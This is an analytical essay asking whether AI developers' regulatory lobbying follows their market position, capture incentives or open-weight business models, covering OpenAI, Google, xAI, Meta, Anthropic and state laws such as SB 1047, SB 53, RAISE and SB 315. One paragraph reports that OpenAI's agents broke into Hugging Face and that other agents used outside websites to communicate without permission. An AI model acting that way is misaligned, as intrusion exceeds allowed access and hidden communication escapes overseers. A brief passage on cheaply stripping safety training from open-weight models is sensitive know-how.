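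Developers can rank differently on other measures of position. Epoch estimates that Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Grok 4 scored three points lower. The computing estimates for both models are speculative, but a company that can buy so much computing power may not expect to trail for long. A company can also have the most customers without having the best model. Capability scores are still the best basis for comparison here, because they cover most developers and nearly the whole period.

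### OpenAI's changes of stance

OpenAI is a good test because much else about it stayed the same. Altman was chief executive at every step below, and the company made its money by selling access to closed models throughout, although it also published two open-weight models in August 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Its best model and the best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | No "high risk" label for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | No scores this early |
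| May 2023 | A US agency to license the most powerful models | GPT-4: 125.8; Claude 2, two months later: 119.4 |
| August 2024 | Defeat of California's SB 1047; federal rules instead | GPT-4o: 129.1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 |
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing, with protection from state rules | o1: 142.7; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | In June: GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.3; Claude Fable 5: 161.0 |

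OpenAI lobbied the EU over its draft AI law before Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, though accounts of the company's hypocrisy often reverse the order. It sent EU officials a white paper in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the lobbying in June 2023, a month after Altman's request. In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, even though people could use it for risky purposes, and that the draft law might label all of its general-purpose models high-risk by default. That label would have brought duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also wanted permission to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions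 or job descriptions.

Altman may therefore have changed his mind about regulation between September 2022 and May 2023, when his company's models became much more capable and it took a long lead. By June 2023 OpenAI also supported a separate category for "foundation models" in the EU law, with a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments. But in the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law, a threat he soon withdrew. He was asking for an American agency that could revoke developers' licences while complaining about European duties that were much closer to becoming law.

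The call for licences fits the relative-position explanation well. No competitor matched GPT-4 for almost a year, and a licensing agency might have held back the companies trying to catch up, much as the airline regulator in Stigler's example kept out new airlines. The agency would also have given the government power over OpenAI's own next model, so the proposal was a concession. But it was far from becoming law, so OpenAI gave up little by making it.

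By August 2024 OpenAI no longer had a clear lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead of GPT-4o, although the difference was well within the margin of error. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, though it supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe. It argued mainly that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

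A preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked Congress for the licensing agency. But none of the federal measures the letter praised would have created licences. They included an executive order, which the letter described mainly in terms of voluntary commitments, and bills to support the US AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education. OpenAI was now opposing a binding state law without saying which binding federal law it wanted.

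The timing doesn't quite support the explanation that OpenAI liked regulation when it was far ahead and stopped liking it once others had caught up. On 12 September 2024, three weeks after the letter, OpenAI released o1-mini and went more than six points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its managers presumably knew in August that the model was coming. If a strong position makes a company favour binding rules, OpenAI had reason to favour them when it wrote the letter, and certainly by the end of the year, when o1 extended its lead.

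Instead it moved further away from them. In a submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would get contracts, access to classified information about threats, and protection from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. When he sent it on 13 March 2025, o1 had led the index for almost three months.

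Lehane did give a reason based on position, but it concerned Chinese competitors. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model showed that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the company was using the same argument about copyright. As in the earlier slowdown example, a rule that two leaders could accept becomes unattractive when a third developer escapes it.

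The scores give this version of the explanation some support. In March 2025, R1 was only 3 points, or two to three months, behind o1. By June 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A binding American law would therefore have carried less risk of losing the lead to China in 2026, when OpenAI came to support one. But OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 had already cited competition with China five months before DeepSeek released R1. The company used the argument before and after the gap narrowed, so the gap probably didn't determine its stance. A change of government explains the March 2025 submission at least as well, since the submission opened with a quotation from President Trump about American dominance.

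The largest change came on 9 September 2026, when Lehane, who had proposed the voluntary scheme 18 months earlier, wrote that AI systems speeding up AI development required "more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI asked Congress to mandate testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports before adjourning in December, and said it would support state laws until Congress acted. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the request included mandatory evaluations before a model's release.

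OpenAI also backed four California bills, some of which it had earlier lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. It gave up little by backing two of them, because the governor signed them the same day. Its request to Congress was more significant, since a federal law would bind OpenAI in every state.

OpenAI's competitive position can't explain this reversal. The company narrowly led Anthropic in both March 2025 and June 2026, and it had just released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date. But the evidence of danger had changed a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other agents had used outside websites to communicate without permission. OpenAI said it was reconsidering bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". It was also under public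 pressure and preparing to sell shares on the stock market, so it may have wanted to look responsible or to get predictable rules. These motives are selfish, but they have little to do with who was ahead.

Critics close to the White House gave a simpler explanation, that the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposal does not fit this explanation well, because it would apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and OpenAI said that the rules should not restrict open models.

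### Google's return to the frontier

Google, by contrast, fell behind in chatbots when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and nothing it released during 2023 scored as high as GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from May 2024, scored 127.1, about 3 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place for three weeks in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro took it for another three weeks in November 2025, when it was 3 points ahead of OpenAI's best model, a larger lead than most.

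Google's stance on testing and disclosure duties hardly moved. If market position mattered much, a company with its history would have fought these duties at first and later accepted them. By mid-2023, Google and Microsoft had both lobbied EU officials to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose models. Perrigo notes that OpenAI's arguments brought it into line with both companies. Google opposed the unamended SB 1047 in 2024 and favoured preemption in 2025, and its trade association fought the Illinois bill in 2026.

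Developers' positions are unusually easy to compare in March 2025 because the White House had asked everyone the same question at the same time. OpenAI had the best model, while Google's best scored about 6.5 points lower, which put it between five and six months behind. Google asked for a federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget, and OpenAI asked for much the same. Just Security found that preemption was a common theme across the submissions. Twelve days after OpenAI's submission, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it showed no sign of having changed its mind about its request.

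Google's record is easier to explain if the company dislikes binding rules on its models whatever its rank than if it lobbied as a future leader. Google may have expected to catch up all along, because it designs its own chips and has enormous revenue, but then it should have favoured duties that smaller developers struggle to meet, and it didn't. Its stance suits a business with many other products and long experience of regulators, but that explanation doesn't depend on whether Google is ahead or behind.

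### Musk and time to catch up

Trailing companies should also want to hold the leaders back, and Musk's support for the pause letter of March 2023 is the best-known example. The letter appeared eight days after GPT-4's release and about two weeks after Musk registered the company that became xAI, which he didn't announce until July. A six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI from extending its lead, while Musk could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained a model up to GPT-4's level.

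He would have gained from the pause, but it is much less clear that this was why he signed. He had been warning about AI for years before he had a company that could profit from the warnings, and many academics with nothing to sell signed the same letter. Six months was also a short time, given that the industry needed almost a year to produce a better model than GPT-4. His signature is weak evidence either way, since he gave up nothing by signing and nobody was obliged to stop.

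SB 1047 is a better test because its testing and liability rules would also have applied to xAI and wouldn't have given any developer time to catch up. A trailing developer would be expected to oppose it, but Musk backed it in August 2024. His support is often counted as acting against his commercial interest, and it may have been, but xAI wasn't clearly trailing by then and may have been in the leading group. It had released Grok-2 that month, and Epoch's score for the December version of Grok-2 is 130.8, about the same as the best model of August.

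Nearly all the important American developers had similar scores that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic were at about 130 and Google was at 127. Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December, scored 127.5. Differences of a few points can't explain why these developers' positions on SB 1047 ranged from OpenAI's opposition to Musk's support.

xAI later went to court against state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by automated systems. By then it was behind again. Grok 4 had matched the score of OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, was 9 points below the leader, or about eight months. The next OpenAI model came out six days later and increased the gap to 12 points.

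The lawsuits against AB 2013 and the Colorado law suggest that xAI will fight paperwork, as the explanation predicts for a trailing company, but they aren't evidence that Musk has given up on safety rules. They can make it look as though he wanted to slow others down when he had no model, then turned against regulation when it became expensive for him. But the two laws deal with data and discrimination, whereas SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm. Someone who fears that AI could kill large numbers of people may still think that a state shouldn't tell a company what to publish about its training data.

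Mistral and Meta also trailed the leading developers, but both opposed restraint instead of asking for time to catch up. Mistral was a new company with far weaker models than OpenAI's when it fought the EU's rules in late 2023, and it was still about ten months behind in May 2025. A cap on the leaders would have helped it considerably, but its chief executive did not ask for one and dismissed warnings of extreme risk. Meta was also about ten months behind when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it spent that year supporting preemption. Both companies publish model weights, which gives them another reason to oppose restraint.

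### How many cases does position sort correctly?

If being ahead or behind predicts a developer's stance, companies in the leading group will support testing and disclosure duties, and trailing companies will oppose them but support a cap on the leaders. These predictions can be checked against twelve cases. Supporting the preemption of state rules without federal rules to replace them counts here as opposing duties. Three companies' positions in August 2024 are too close to the boundary to classify.

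| Case | Position | Predicted | Actual | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, licensing, 2023 | Leading | Support | Support | Yes |
| OpenAI, SB 1047, 2024 | Leading | Support | Oppose | No |
| OpenAI, state rules, March 2025 | Leading | Support | Oppose | No |
| OpenAI, national rules, September 2026 | Leading | Support | Support | Yes |
| Google, EU duties, by mid-2023 | Trailing | Oppose | Oppose | Yes |
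| Google, SB 1047, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Oppose | Unclear |
| Google, state rules, 2025 | Leading | Support | Oppose | No |
| Musk, pause letter, 2023 | Trailing | Support | Support | Yes |
| Musk, SB 1047, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Support | Unclear |
| xAI, state laws, 2025–26 | Trailing | Oppose | Oppose | Yes |
| Meta, SB 1047, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Oppose | Unclear |
| Mistral, EU duties, 2023 | Trailing | Oppose | Oppose | Yes |

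Being ahead or behind correctly predicts a developer's stance in six of the nine clear cases. If Google, Meta and xAI were all in the leading group in August 2024, it would correctly predict seven of twelve, because of those three, only Musk's stance would fit. If all three were trailing, it would correctly predict eight of twelve.

A cruder rule, that developers oppose every restraint whatever their position, also gets eight out of twelve right. It fails on OpenAI in 2023 and 2026 and on both of Musk's early positions. Knowing who was ahead therefore adds little or nothing to the assumption that companies dislike being regulated. The exact totals shouldn't be given much weight, because the cases are few and not independent, with four involving OpenAI. Adding Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which its position predicts correctly, would still leave the two rules within a case or two of each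 other.

Market position predicts the stance of trailing developers much better than that of leading ones. It fits all four clear trailing cases, but only two of the five leading ones. In three of the trailing cases, a company that was behind and short of staff opposed new duties, which it had an obvious reason to do. The fourth is Musk's signature on the pause letter, the only case here of a trailing developer asking for time.

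Leading developers behaved much less predictably. OpenAI supported binding rules when it was far ahead, opposed them when its lead was narrow, and later supported them again with an equally narrow lead. Google opposed them throughout. A leading company may be able to afford regulation, but these records suggest that other factors determine whether it asks for it.

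## Do the rules that leading developers support burden their rivals more?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported binding rules on AI, and critics accuse them of doing so to hold back smaller competitors. For that to work, a rule has to shift sales from those competitors to the leaders. The texts of three state laws allow a fairly direct check, because at least one of the two companies backed each law. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and both expressed support for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025.

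### Who the laws cover and what they ask

In all three laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and Illinois also count affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large.

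| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Senate text) |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
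| Fee towards the cost of supervision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The main duty is to write and follow a safety framework. According to the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what the developer does about them, and how it protects the weights. It must also cover risks from models used only internally. The developer writes its own framework, but breaking it is a violation. The law is concerned with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release.

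Anthropic and OpenAI are both covered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, and Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold. A company can't avoid the laws by moving to another state, because they apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

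A startup that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million has much less to do. In California it must report serious incidents, avoid punishing whistleblowers, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the clause on civil penalties names only large developers. A company whose models stay below 10²⁶ operations has none of the duties of a frontier developer, however much it earns.

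Such a company can still be a serious competitor. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Yet R1 was close behind OpenAI's best model in early 2025. Later DeepSeek models may well be larger, but a leader that wanted to burden its competitors would be unlikely to choose a threshold that exempts a model like R1.

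New York's legislature first passed a version that would have better suited a leader hoping to take sales from startups. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which could include a startup with rich investors and almost no revenue. It also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending test with the revenue test, dropped the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. These changes helped startups as well as the leaders. With startups exempt, a leader hoping to take their sales would have had no reason to support the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

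California's lawmakers deliberately spared small companies, and SB 53's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The lawmakers also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers reported too little. The law therefore required very little new work from the most careful leaders and more from large developers that had done less. This gives Anthropic a small advantage over careless competitors, but any competitor that has to catch up on frameworks has more than $500 million in revenue to pay for the work.

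### How much would an audit cost?

The annual audit in Illinois is the most expensive new duty in the three laws and the most likely to burden a smaller company. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to State Assembly staff, but the final law does not. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result.

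Nobody has yet carried out one of these audits, so there is no market price. The prices in this table are assumptions, and the percentages show each price as a share of annual revenue.

| Assumed price of the audit | Firm with $501 million | Firm with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $2 million | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| $10 million | 2% | 0.02% |

Critics are right that the audit, whatever its price, takes a share of the smaller firm's revenue about 100 times as large as the larger firm's. But 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to drive a competitor out of the market or keep it from entering. The audit is also annual and doesn't delay releases.

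Training costs far more than the $2 million audit. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The audit would add 1.4% to the cost of that run, and a frontier developer pays for many other runs. Staff would probably cost more than the auditor. If the smaller firm needed 20 extra employees at $500,000 each, they would cost another 2% of its revenue, which might matter if its margins were thin.

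A shortage of auditors could hurt newcomers more than the audit fee does, and it is a more plausible way for the Illinois law to protect the leaders, though this is speculation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If only a few qualified firms exist by then, OpenAI and Google could book them well ahead, while a company that has just passed $500 million would have 90 days to find one.

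The companies' own behaviour also counts against the accusation. Google and Meta favoured preemption, and their trade association fought SB 315. Each earns well over $100 billion a year, so a fixed cost would be a smaller share of revenue for them than for Anthropic or OpenAI. If large companies wanted such laws to burden small ones, these two should have supported them most strongly.

### Who accuses the companies of capture?

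The accusation is older than any of these laws. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's term "bootleggers" for the chief executives who would profit if the government created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, so he had a stake in the argument too.

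The objection was strong in 2023 against the licensing agency that Altman had just proposed, which could have kept newcomers out of the market altogether. It is much weaker against the three state laws, because none of them requires government approval before release.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, revived the accusation in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law. He said Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. A draft executive order used almost the same language about the people behind laws in California and Colorado, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. But SB 53 largely exempts startups, and Colorado's discrimination law has little to do with the catastrophes Anthropic warns about. Sacks may have a better case about the many other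 bills before state legislatures, since a startup may struggle to keep track of them all even if no single law burdens it much.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that a rule written for one technology concentrates its benefits on a few organised companies and spreads its costs thinly over everybody else, so the organised companies put more effort into shaping it. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to influence the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. This is a reason to distrust new statutes in general, but it doesn't show whether the companies will push for more rules or fewer. In practice, Google and Meta mostly pushed for fewer.

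Supporters of the laws usually point to the exemptions, and add that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for rules that bind mainly themselves. Both replies are accurate for the three state laws, but the exemptions could be narrowed. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and according to its findings, models from smaller companies may one day need legislation too. An investor who hopes that a startup will grow past $500 million in revenue also has some reason to care about the rules above that threshold.

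The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different reply, that an industry usually captures its regulator slowly and out of sight, through years of technical meetings, shared staff and small amendments. A chief executive who says on television that his product might kill people is behaving very differently, and he invites rules that he can't control. Tabarrok's argument makes the public warnings look more sincere, but it also means that we can't rule out capture by reading laws that have barely come into force, because the favours would come later, for example when officials decide what counts as an adequate audit.

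### Ferguson and the antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver from competition law for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded a few days later that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver.

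An exemption from competition law would benefit the leading companies more directly than a safety law does, because it would remove a limit on them. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. If the leaders could agree to release new models later, each could keep charging for its current model with less fear that another leader would overtake it. Smaller companies could use the delay to catch up, unless regulation held them back too. Ferguson's suspicion of combining an exemption with regulation therefore makes economic sense, even though neither would be very suspicious by itself.

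It is less clear how much protection the companies wanted. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver for such talks. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing doctrine allows companies to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. If Lehane and the experts are right, a waiver for safety talks would add little, and only a broader one would be worth lobbying for. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking contributors whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

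### What do we know about how companies influence policy?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts were mainly concerned that the industry would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. By contrast, arguments about capture often assume that companies want more regulation than the public needs.

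Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said that companies control the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven mentioned the status of people from the industry, which can make officials inclined to trust them.

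Interviews are a good way to learn about this kind of influence, because much of it happens in private, but they can't show how much it matters. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting mean that the experts had noticed it or believed in it, and people in the same field may have picked up the belief from one another. Even an expert who saw a company request an amendment and lawmakers adopt it can't tell whether they would have adopted it anyway. The interviews also predate all three state laws.

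Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract and help classify the evidence in them. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. This doesn't fit the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match.

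Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments are probably not enough by themselves to produce this kind of capture. They measured what people sent to agencies but not what agencies did with it. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that wants to change a rule may do better in a meeting, where its influence would be hard to trace with either method.

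### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico gave a rare view of such lobbying when it published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress and hadn't meant to make public. In June, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not state laws on matters such as child safety.

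It would replace them with similar federal duties on frameworks, model reports, incidents and whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models, and would report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Neither Commerce nor any other federal agency could block a model on its own authority. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to do so, and the model would have to pose an imminent danger on much the same scale as what SB 53 defines as a catastrophe.

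Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim found the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

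The preemption clause attracted some of the strongest criticism. It would replace the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, without giving Commerce that power. Commerce also couldn't set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, had raised a similar objection to another federal draft in July. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

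Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the clause. In his statement in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress will support only a law that limits regulation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a company that wanted a rigorous law would begin with such a weak one.

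Anthropic's draft bill is more likely meant to protect Anthropic than to hurt its competitors. Bullock, whom Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered the draft fairly reasonable and noted that it is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a hostile president could most easily turn against one company. Zvi was more critical and concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Preempting the three state laws would save small developers very little, because those laws already exempt them from most duties. Most of the savings would go to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including Google and Meta, Anthropic's richest competitors.

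## Does releasing model weights predict opposition to restraint?

A company that publishes its weights can obey California's SB 53 about as easily as one that keeps them private, because the law doesn't require control of a model after release. To test whether business model matters, we need a rule that open-weight developers would struggle to meet. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, was much closer to such a rule.

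### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its users or withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it. Suppose a developer learns a week after release that its model can help people attack power grids. If it sells access through an API, it can add a filter the same day or, if nothing else works, switch the model off. If it has published the weights, it can correct the version on its website, but anyone who downloaded the first version can keep using it.

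Both sides of the argument accept that model weights are hard to control after release. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, Amodei wrote that open-weight models are hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

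Safeguards can also be very cheap to remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. The same legal duty can therefore require very different things of developers that release weights and developers that don't.

| Duty | API seller | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Switches off its own servers | Can switch off only its own copies |
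| Fix a dangerous fault | Changes the model for every customer | Publishes a new version and hopes people switch |
| Watch for misuse | Checks requests and bans customers | Can't see what people do with their copies |
| Test before release | Tests the model with its safeguards on | Must also test what others could turn the model into |

OpenAI faced the last of these problems when it prepared two open-weight models in 2025. Altman postponed their release for extra safety tests because, he said, the company couldn't take the weights back. OpenAI researchers also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do. It still performed worse in those areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and the company released both models in August.

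### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It addressed critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and unsafe modifications and be able to shut it down completely, according to Inside Global Tech. The developer would also have had to test the model before releasing it, and could not have released it if that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

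Opponents called the shutdown duty a kill switch and said no open-weight developer could build one. That objection was fairer against the early drafts than against the bill that passed, which applied the duty only to copies the developer controlled. Meta could have met it by being able to switch off its own servers.

The rules on modified copies were harder to meet. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a developer's written safety protocol had to consider whether people could modify the model, or use it to create another one, in a way that might enable a critical harm. Someone who spent less than $10 million retraining a copy had no duties under the bill, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent that copy from causing a critical harm. Someone who spent more could become responsible for the new model instead.

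A court would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care. An API seller could cite its filters, its monitoring and the customers it had banned, while an open-weight developer could cite only what it did before release. If the open-weight developer's tests showed that a cheap modification would make the model dangerous, it might have had to keep the weights private. For a company whose strategy depended on publishing weights, that would have mattered more than the cost of the tests.

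But the thresholds excluded every model that Meta had published by then, so Meta was defending its freedom to publish future models. Its largest published model, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the compute threshold.

An earlier draft of the bill also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. As training becomes more efficient, cheaper models match older and more expensive ones, so the draft could have covered a small open-weight developer that had not spent $100 million. Lawmakers dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost threshold, which removed much of the risk to small developers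 and universities.

### Who opposed it?

If publishing weights determines a company's stance, Meta should have opposed the bill, and companies that kept their best models private should have been able to accept it.

| Company | Its best model in August 2024 | Stance on the bill | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open weights | Against | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | Against | No |
| Google | Closed | Against | No |
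| Anthropic | Closed | Cautiously for, after amendments | Yes |
| xAI | Closed | Musk for | Yes |

The prediction is right in three cases out of five, the same as assuming that every company opposes every rule. xAI is hard to classify because it had published the weights of an earlier model, Grok-1, in March 2024. Google also published weights, but only for its smaller Gemma models.

OpenAI and Google's opposition to the bill is harder to explain by whether they released weights, because both ran their best models on computers they controlled and could have met the duties that threatened Meta. Besides preferring federal rules, OpenAI said that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint. Meta similarly complained that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. But Meta also argued that it would discourage companies from publishing weights, which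 OpenAI and Google had little reason to say. The business model seems to have affected what the companies complained about more than whether they complained.

In August 2024, lawmakers amended the bill to remove a planned state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury, and to replace a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had suggested, and it softened its position accordingly. OpenAI wrote a letter opposing the bill within a week of the amendments. The two companies sold access to similar models in similar ways, so here too their business model can't explain why only Anthropic's position changed.

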